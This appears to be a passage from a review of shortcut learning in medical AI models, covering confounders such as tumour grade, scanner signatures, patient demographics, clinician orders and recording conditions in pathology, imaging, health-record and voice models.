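Within TCGA, restricting the test to high-grade tumours lowered the AUC by 0.06 or 0.09, so grade accounted for some of the score. Both models still ranked high-grade tumours much better than chance. Testing on the other collection lowered the AUC more.

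Dawood and colleagues attribute those losses to a change in the link between grade and mutation, since high-grade tumours more often had TP53 mutations in TCGA but less often in CPTAC. This can explain why the AUC for all tumours fell. It explains the last column less well, because every tumour there is high-grade and grade can hardly affect the ranking. Another of their TP53 models fell from an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA to 0.36 on those in CPTAC, which is worse than chance. Other correlated biomarkers or differences in staining or scanning may have contributed, as may chance if the group was small.

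The researchers also trained separate models for each grade of breast cancer. The AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 with all grades together to about 0.73 within grades. Part of that drop could come from training each model on fewer slides. To check whether population differences explained the drop, they repeated the analysis with White patients only. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that helps doctors decide on hormone therapy, still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours.

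Grade may not always be a confounder. If a mutation makes tumours grow in a more disorderly way, high grade is a consequence of the mutation, and a model that uses grade has found a real sign of the mutation. Holding grade constant would then remove some legitimate information along with the shortcut. But a prediction based on grade would still be mostly redundant, because the pathologist has already graded the tumour.

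For this reason, comparing a model with a cue-only baseline is at least as informative as the stratified tests. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), an account of the study from the lead researchers' own university, reports that the models reached just over 80% accuracy on certain tasks, while grade alone reached around 75%. The slide models therefore gained about five percentage points over using the grade already in the patient's file. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) also reports that grade-only models sometimes performed nearly as well as the complex ones.

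### Would a better model solve the problem?

Two of the reviewers doubted that the results held for biomarker prediction in general. One pointed to a study by McCaw and colleagues that reported robust predictions from multivariable models, and asked whether the problem was specific to the methods Dawood and colleagues chose. The other suspected that differences between patient populations, rather than tumour biology, caused the results.

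In response to the first reviewer, Dawood and colleagues added models based on TITAN, a large network already trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. The models in the endometrial table use TITAN. The TITAN models also performed worse within subgroups, including when a model predicted several biomarkers together and could in principle have learned to separate them. Dawood and colleagues replied that studies like the one by McCaw and colleagues report overall accuracy and usually don't test whether it holds within subgroups. They agreed with the second reviewer that links between biomarkers can differ between populations, and said this was their point, because developers train models as though the links were stable.

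A model that relies on grade to predict a biomarker could still do well on an external test, because the two may be just as strongly linked at the new hospital. Collecting more slides may not solve the problem. The researchers argue that a model would need examples of nearly every plausible combination of biomarkers to tell them apart, and current collections don't contain these.

Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models are not suitable substitutes for molecular tests but can, with caution, support triage or supplement other evidence. A reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard test gives the answer directly. The researchers agreed that the models should not replace such tests in routine care, and suggested using them where the test is unavailable or too expensive to run on everyone. Examples are old tissue collections, and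 drug research in which a model picks out the samples worth testing. Even for triage, they want the accuracy to be stable across grades and a laboratory test to confirm the result.

### Scanners and laboratories

Tissue slides also carry traces of where they came from. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes a study in which deep learning models could easily identify which institution had submitted a slide. Foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of unlabelled slides. Developers then train a small model on those features for a specific task. If the slides are varied enough, a foundation model might in principle learn to ignore differences between laboratories and so be less affected by a slide's origin.

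Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, tested eight well-known foundation models and found that their features contain information about which scanner produced a slide. They trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from a foundation model's features, using slides from one clinical trial, and tested it on slides from another. The classifier chose among five scanners and was right at least 98.6% of the time with every foundation model, and always right with one.

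That result shows only that the features contain the scanner's signature, not that medical predictions depend on it. The researchers tested for that dependence with two slides from each of 2,875 patients with colorectal cancer. A UK laboratory had cut, stained and scanned one slide. The other was slightly thicker, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained and scanned it, using five different scanners. Small models built on the foundation models then predicted how each patient would fare.

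The predicted prognosis often depended on which of a patient's images the model received. For six of the foundation models, the prognosis was the same in 85% to 91% of comparisons between two images from one patient. For the other two, Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, it was the same in about 82% and 75%, respectively.

Some of this variation could be legitimate, because two slices of one tumour are not identical. But all five scans of the Norwegian slide showed exactly the same tissue, and the predictions still differed substantially. Rescanning a slide works like a counterfactual edit, except that the change is real instead of simulated. It does not establish a shortcut in the strict sense, because an unfamiliar scanner might disrupt a model's predictions even if the model never learned that one scanner's patients live longer. That would be distribution shift.

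Henriksen and colleagues reduced the variation without changing the foundation models. They trained the small models on tissue scanned on several machines, with one penalty when the same patch produced different features on different machines and another when the final scores for the same tissue differed. Agreement then rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models.

The repair also improved accuracy on a second task, predicting whether an early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With features from the foundation model Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and agreement between images from the same patient rose from 80% to 97%. This suggests that the scanner's signature had been obscuring useful information. To use the method, however, developers need slides scanned on more than one machine. The best strength for the penalties also varied widely between foundation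 models and tasks, and accuracy fell when they were too strong.

### Individual machines of the same model

Research on photoacoustic imaging suggests that scanner signatures may remain even if a hospital buys the same model of machine for every site. In this newer technique, a device sends light into the body and detects the ultrasound that the tissue emits in response, which makes blood vessels visible.

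Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four imaging devices of the same model in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Each device left its own pattern in the images, caused by electrical noise, worn sensors and the membrane that covers the probe. The researchers' correction procedure removed much of the visible pattern, but networks could still tell the devices apart almost perfectly. They did better than chance even on small patches of an image. Each device's pattern was therefore spread across the image, as in the chest X-rays from different hospitals, so cropping would not remove it.

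The images came from two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, according to *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil reports that when the device correlated with patients' health, models trained to detect the disease used the device's signature as a shortcut. In a young field with few machines, this correlation could easily arise by accident. If one clinic scans the healthy volunteers and another scans the patients, the data have the same flaw as the early COVID-19 datasets.

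### Instruments and lighting in gallbladder surgery

In surgical video, the cue comes from the surgeon's actions. Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small cuts, guided by a camera inside the abdomen. Cutting in the wrong place can cause serious injury, so developers have trained models to mark on the video where cutting is safe and where it is dangerous.

Protserov and colleagues studied such a model, trained on images in which experts had outlined the two zones. The full dataset contained 2,627 images from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, and instruments were visible in 2,473 of the images. Competent surgeons mostly cut where it is safe and also point the light there, so a model could identify the safe zone from the tip of the instrument or the brightest tissue.

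An external test would not expose this, because good surgeons work the same way everywhere. The researchers looked for short stretches of video in which the instruments moved while the background stayed nearly still. They found 23, selected 50 pairs of frames from each, and measured how much the model's zones overlapped within each pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that ignored the instruments would score close to 1. The average was 0.87, and in the worst video it was 0.67.

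A moving instrument also covers and uncovers tissue, so even a sound model might change its answer a little. The researchers' attempts to fix the problem help separate this effect from reliance on the instrument itself. They trained new models on images with pictures of instruments pasted at random positions, so that an instrument no longer indicated the safe zone.

| Training images | Average overlap | Overlap in the worst video |
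|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| Two black instrument shapes pasted in | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| Two real instruments pasted in | 0.908 | 0.765 |

Real instruments made the model more consistent in 19 of the 23 videos, whereas the black shapes barely helped, even though they hid just as much tissue. This suggests that the original model responded to the appearance of the instruments. The repair was partial, since the zones still shifted when the instruments moved.

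To test the effect of lighting, the researchers artificially brightened part of an image and compared the model's answers before and after. The answers changed most when the bright spot was inside the zone the model had marked as safe, where a surgeon would normally point the light. On average, the model then relabeled 5% of the area it had first marked as dangerous as safe, and another 5% as background. After the model was trained with random bright spots, these figures dropped to 1.5% and 3.3%.

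The repaired model was only slightly better than the original at reproducing the experts' outlines on the test images. Protserov and colleagues had expected this, because the shortcut works on the test images too.

The repair should matter most when the instrument is in the wrong place. If the safe zone follows the instrument, a trainee who is about to cut in a dangerous area may see that area marked as safe. The shortcut would then make the system least reliable for trainees, who could benefit most from it. Protserov and colleagues have not yet tested the models on operations by less experienced surgeons, so this is a prediction based on how the shortcut works.

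## Do medical imaging models use race, sex or age as shortcuts?

Developers can't crop a patient's age, sex or race out of an image the way they can crop out a ruler. These attributes are also harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Breast cancer is more common in women, for example, so a model that takes sex into account may be more accurate on average and still miss the disease in a man. The first question is whether models can detect these attributes at all.

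### Recognising race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99 on three large US collections of chest X-rays, and between 0.96 and 0.98 when the networks were tested on a collection they had not been trained on. Networks could also recognise race from chest CT scans and, less reliably, from mammograms.

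Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category, so a network that predicts race from an image must be using something in the body or the image that correlates with it. They tested several candidates by predicting race from each one without the image.

| Information used | AUC for race | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
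| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the images do. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference, and networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race. In most cases, one ninth of the X-ray was enough to recognise it. Some networks could still do so when the images were filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

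However, the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with equal disease distribution. The article does not explain this figure, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, reached a different conclusion. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their race predictions were poor and did not generalise well. The researchers think the models inferred race from known confounders. The X-ray networks did generalise, so they probably weren't relying on a quirk of one hospital, but several US hospitals could share the same confounders.

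Gichoya and colleagues also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They did not test this, but inferred it from their own finding and earlier reports that diagnostic models perform unequally. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), comes a little closer to a test because it looked for race in networks trained for other tasks. A network trained to re-identify patients contained enough information to predict race with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.90. As with the probes discussed earlier, this shows only that the network encodes race.

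### Does a diagnostic model use what it encodes?

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct test, in which researchers vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether the gaps between groups change.

Their main example was a model that detects pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in the NIH chest X-rays. One part of the model turns the image into features, and a small output layer turns the features into a diagnosis. The researchers added another output layer that predicted the patient's age from the same features, and they scaled its influence on the features during training. A positive setting made the features carry more information about age, and a negative setting made them carry less. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

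For each model, they measured two things:

- To measure encoding, they froze the features and trained a new predictor of age on them. The smaller its average error in years, the more the features reveal about age.
- To measure unfairness, they calculated how steeply the true-positive and false-positive rates change with age.

If a model uses age as a shortcut, performance gaps between age groups should widen as it encodes age more strongly. If the encoding is incidental, changing it should have no systematic effect on those gaps. Age can be a legitimate risk factor, so Brown and colleagues call the effect a shortcut only if encoding age more strongly does not considerably improve accuracy.

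They repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the data, one biased and one balanced. In the original images, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The biased version increased this difference to 11 years, and the balanced version roughly removed it. They also tested race in a model for enlarged hearts and age in a model for skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding goes with larger gaps.

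| Condition and attribute | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion model relied slightly on age as a shortcut in the original data and much more in the biased data. In the race experiment, some models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so the ordinary model's reliance on race brought no benefit.

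The experiment also shows that a model's encoding of age is, on its own, weak evidence that it uses age as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age among models trained on balanced data and by 47% among those trained on biased data.

One study presents acne as a case of unfairness without a shortcut. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the correlation (0.18) was not statistically significant. However, it is so close to the 0.22 for effusion that chance could easily explain the difference, so the acne result is better treated as undecided.

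Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, studied the same question by comparing which parts of an image models rely on. They built a deliberately extreme dataset of 10,000 chest X-rays, in which 4,975 of 5,000 women had an effusion and 4,975 of 5,000 men did not. They trained one model on these images, another on balanced images and a third to recognise sex.

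The OSCAR method divides each image into regions and uses heatmaps to rank the regions by importance to each model. It then measures how closely the biased model's ranking correlates with the sex classifier's, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. On X-rays this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell as the researchers added more men with effusions and women without.

A probe for sex was less informative. With one network design, it recovered sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the biased model and 0.91 from the balanced one, even though the biased model was much less accurate for its worst-served group. With another design, the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.76, so how strongly a model encodes sex does sometimes reflect the bias. OSCAR's evidence is correlational and depends on the quality of the heatmaps. The results from skewed data also show that a model can learn to use sex, but give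 little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary hospital data.

Achara and colleagues then tried to repair the biased models by reducing the influence of the suspicious regions. This worked well on a separate task using photographs of faces, where accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% with the first design. On X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% with that design and fell slightly with the other. Signs of sex may be spread across the X-ray, for example in the shadow of breast tissue, and an effusion does not always appear in the same place.

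### Why fairness at one hospital may not last at another

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied many more models, including 3,456 trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. They compared how often each model missed a disease, or wrongly reported that an ill patient had no findings, in different groups of patients. These error rates differed by as much as 30% between age groups.

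Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that detect healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion and 0.59 for sex in models that detect collapsed lungs. This is consistent with shortcut learning, but it is weaker evidence than Brown and colleagues' experiment because the models differed in other training settings that could affect both encoding and fairness.

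Training methods that discourage reliance on an attribute could close the fairness gaps on new images from the same Boston hospital with little loss of AUC. But fairness on those images did not reliably predict fairness on outside data. In five of 16 combinations of condition and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data. In three others, the link was positive but weak.

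Yang and colleagues explain this by separating a model's gap between groups at a new hospital into two parts: the gap it already had, and the difference in how much the move affects each group. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, initially misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The original gap was so small that removing it could not have prevented this.

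Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model when developers have data from only one hospital. Among models with acceptable accuracy, those that encoded the least about an attribute had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than those that were fairest at the original hospital. Encoding an attribute does not prove that a model uses it, but keeping that encoding low seems to be a useful precaution.

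Equal error rates can come with unequal calibration, meaning that predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease better in some groups than in others. Among models that detect healthy X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration. A predicted risk of 20% could then correspond to different actual frequencies of disease in young and old patients. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both error rates and calibration.

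### Which patients are wrongly declared healthy?

A missed disease can be especially harmful if a hospital uses the model for triage, because a patient wrongly labeled healthy will wait longer for a doctor. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often this error, called underdiagnosis, occurred in models trained on each of three public collections and on all three combined (707,626 images in total).

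In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The Stanford and combined data also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. In the NIH data, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although very few patients were over 80.

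Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (healthy patients labeled as ill). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have raised both error rates, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups.

But the same pattern can arise with an unbiased model if disease rates differ between the groups and some labels are wrong. Suppose a perfect model is tested on 1,000 older patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 younger patients, a tenth of them ill. In each group, the labelling software mislabels 5% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones.

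| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actually ill / healthy | 500 / 500 | 100 / 900 |
| Labelled ill | 475 ill + 25 healthy | 95 ill + 45 healthy |
| Labelled healthy | 475 healthy + 25 ill | 855 healthy + 5 ill |
| Apparent underdiagnosis | 25 / 500 = 5% | 45 / 140 = 32% |
| Apparent overdiagnosis | 25 / 500 = 5% | 5 / 860 = 0.6% |

The model appears to miss disease in a third of the ill younger patients, even though it makes no mistakes. This explanation is most plausible for age, because far fewer of the patients under 20 in the real data were ill. For women or Black patients, its importance depends on how disease rates and label errors differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves warn that nobody had checked whether the labelling software works equally well for every group.

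Label errors can also hide a gap in accuracy between groups. If doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients and the labels come from the doctors' reports, a model that misses the same cases will appear correct.

The results also depend on which patients were sampled. The Boston data include race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, so the results for these attributes may not apply to everyone who gets an X-ray. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, which may be one reason for its different results. Brown and colleagues add that a disease can look different in different groups, so a model may simply have seen too few examples of one form.

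Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across groups even if disease rates differ, because a patient wrongly sent home is harmed whatever caused the error. That is a reasonable standard for judging a model, but fixing a model requires knowing the cause, since discouraging it from using race won't correct bad labels or supply missing examples.

### Do foundation models show the same pattern?

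Current foundation models clearly encode sex, but the evidence that they encode race is weaker. At least one also has large gaps in underdiagnosis. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 detection methods to the features of seven networks, including the X-ray foundation model RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, which handles medical images and text.

Three of the methods detected a shortcut even in random data without one, so only the other ten are informative. On the Stanford X-rays, between three and five of the ten detected sex as a shortcut, and three or four detected age and race. On the Boston X-rays, two or three detected sex, and two detected age and race. These counts may be slightly too high, because two of the ten also gave false positives on random data with 512 numbers per example, and RAD-DINO describes each image with 768. However, only one of those two tended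 to detect shortcuts in the X-rays.

A simple probe of RAD-DINO's features identified sex almost perfectly in the Boston images. Probes did not detect race in any of the networks. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the features encode race in a more complex form, which would fit Gichoya and colleagues' results. But within each network, exactly the same methods flagged age and race, which suggests that the flags are too crude to show much about either. The researchers also grouped all non-White patients together in the Boston data, which could hide differences between them. They do not claim that the models rely on any of these attributes.

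Gaps in diagnosis have also persisted. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used the Boston X-rays to test a model that handles images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, so differences in disease rates and labels could also explain part of this gap.

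## What do models of health records and recorded voices learn from the way care is given?

Hospital records describe how ill patients are, but they also show which tests staff ordered, how urgently they wanted them and which drugs they gave. Staff do more for patients who worry them, so a model can predict an outcome from signs of that worry instead of from the illness. For example, a doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably already worried about the patient. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of laboratory tests by Agniel and colleagues. For 68% of the tests associated with mortality, the day and hour of the order and the time since the previous one predicted death better than the test result did.

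### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower risk of death.

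Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

A hypothetical example shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die at home, but only 5% die after intensive care. The records contain only the 5% rate, so an accurate model gives patients with asthma less than half the risk of the others. If a hospital sends them home because of their low scores, their risk rises to 20%. As with chest drains, an external test would not reveal the problem, because the predictions are accurate as long as nobody uses them to decide on care.

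The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a weight, had an AUC of 0.77. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without that variable, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but a person could find its weight and change it.

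Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people can still inspect, because it graphs each variable's effect. On 14,199 patients from the same project, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but an expert could delete or redraw the asthma graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason.

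Another graph showed that the model lowered a patient's predicted risk when the value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was missing. This suggests that doctors skipped the test when a patient looked healthy. Few reviewers would find this pattern as suspicious as the asthma rule, although it relies just as much on the doctors' judgment.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

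Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria) and tests for lactate (a substance that rises in severe illness) as signs that staff already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

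| Scores included in the test | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff had acted, the model did no better than chance. Excluding only the scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUC to 0.53, while excluding only those after a fluid order lowered it less, to 0.61. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this difference fits the explanation that the model relied on clinical suspicion.

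However, predicting earlier is harder. Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two tests, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall for Epic's model could therefore be unrelated to its use of orders as a cue.

The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers represented each stay by its highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. Many patients without sepsis probably had far more scores to take a maximum from, which could lower the AUC, even below 0.5.

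According to Kamran and colleagues, a 2021 external validation at the same hospital had already found similar accuracy before onset. It also found that scores often did not reach the alert threshold until staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports consistent results from 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

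Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a different definition of sepsis, and it is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. Before patients met the criteria, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

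The second version therefore does not seem to depend on those orders. It could still use subtler signs of concern, since its inputs include medication, procedures and nurses' assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available.

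Even without a shortcut, the new version raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately. A single score may therefore tell a doctor less than the published figures suggest.

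Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A model can also pick up signs of clinical suspicion from an image. Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, where 3% of 23,602 images showed a fracture. The network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, networks could identify the scanner perfectly and predict, with an AUC of 0.79, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

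A model given only facts about the hospital's routine, including the scanner, the department and the time of the scan, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its performance.

The researchers then tested the image network on selections in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| Patients without fractures resemble those with fractures in | Network's AUC |
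|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test, the network was guessing. Matching on age and sex, a common precaution, would have missed the problem almost entirely.

But Gale and colleagues' network for the same task, developed on X-rays from Australian emergency departments, kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching, although those patients could be matched on fewer variables. Their system first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas the New York network processed the whole X-ray at 299 by 299. It was also trained on more fractures and better labels. The New York network may have relied on hospital routine because it could hardly detect the fractures.

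This kind of shortcut can mislead a doctor even when the prediction is accurate. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may count the fall twice by treating the network's score as independent evidence when it partly reflects the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that combined the image score and the patient's details as if they were independent. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but a doctor cannot tell which patients it affects.

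### COVID-19 in recorded coughs and voices

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from sounds that people could record on a phone. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers that reported evidence that this could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

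Their best model, which used recordings of a spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846 on a random selection of these people. The AUC fell to 0.619 when the infected and uninfected people in the test were matched by age, gender and reported symptoms.

The difference came largely from recruitment. Many participants had taken a test because they felt ill, and both symptoms and infection affected who joined the study. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among participants, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2% infected. A model that could detect from a recording whether someone was ill would therefore do well in the study even if it could not distinguish COVID-19 from other illnesses.

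The remaining 0.619 may reflect sounds caused by the disease, or unmeasured differences such as background noise. Coppock and colleagues tried to settle this by removing the test cases that a very simple classifier got right. They attributed the simple classifier's correct answers to such differences. The main model then did no better than chance on the remaining cases. This is weak evidence, because removing the easiest cases would lower almost any model's score.

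An audio model that relies on symptoms is less useful when people can report those symptoms themselves. In a test group built to resemble the general population, a questionnaire on symptoms and demographics worked slightly better than audio, with an AUC of 0.757 compared with 0.733. Combining them gave 0.787, a small but statistically significant improvement. Whether the combination would make a better screening test depended on how common the infection was and on the burden of isolating people unnecessarily.

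### Diagnoses from silence

In some voice datasets, a model can detect disease without using the patient's speech. The Pitt corpus, which hundreds of papers cite, contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) cut out all the speech and joined up the silences. A model trained on these silences detected the disease with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the full recordings.

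Joining the silences removed the information about how long each one lasted, so the model could not have used long pauses, which could be a real symptom. The researchers concluded that it used background noise and other traces of the recording conditions. After they reduced the noise and equalised the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and 82% on full recordings. Since 168 of the 267 people had Alzheimer's, always answering "Alzheimer's" would also be right about 63% of the time. The cleaned silences therefore seem to contain almost no usable cues, though the speech still contains some.

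In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other datasets. The table shows weighted F1 scores for one of their three ways of describing the sound. These scores account for both missed cases and false alarms, and have a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Prediction | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
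| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Jouaiti and Ma write that silence frequently did as well as full recordings across all the datasets, but the evidence is more mixed than that. In MDVR-KCL, silence was much less informative than speech. In DAIC-WOZ, about 76% of the speakers were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The two equal scores may simply mean that the model learned nothing from either input. (With another description of the sound, both scores were 0.74.)

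TORGO looks more suspicious, and the features that most influenced predictions on it measured loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. But the result is based on only about three people, because a fifth of the 15 speakers were held back for testing. The UCLASS result shows only that the place where a recording was made can be identified from the recording, much as the hospital can be identified from an X-ray.

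### Gender and smoking in clinical notes

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, once with the patient described as male and once as female. The answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout, 53.5% for high blood pressure and 25.1% overall, although the evidence in the summary was the same.

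The abstract describes this as swapping a word in the notes, but according to the methods section, the researchers changed only the prompt. The prompt could therefore contradict a note that uses "he" or "she". Small language models can also be sensitive to wording in general, so one would need to know how often a neutral change flips the answer before attributing the full 25.1% to gender.

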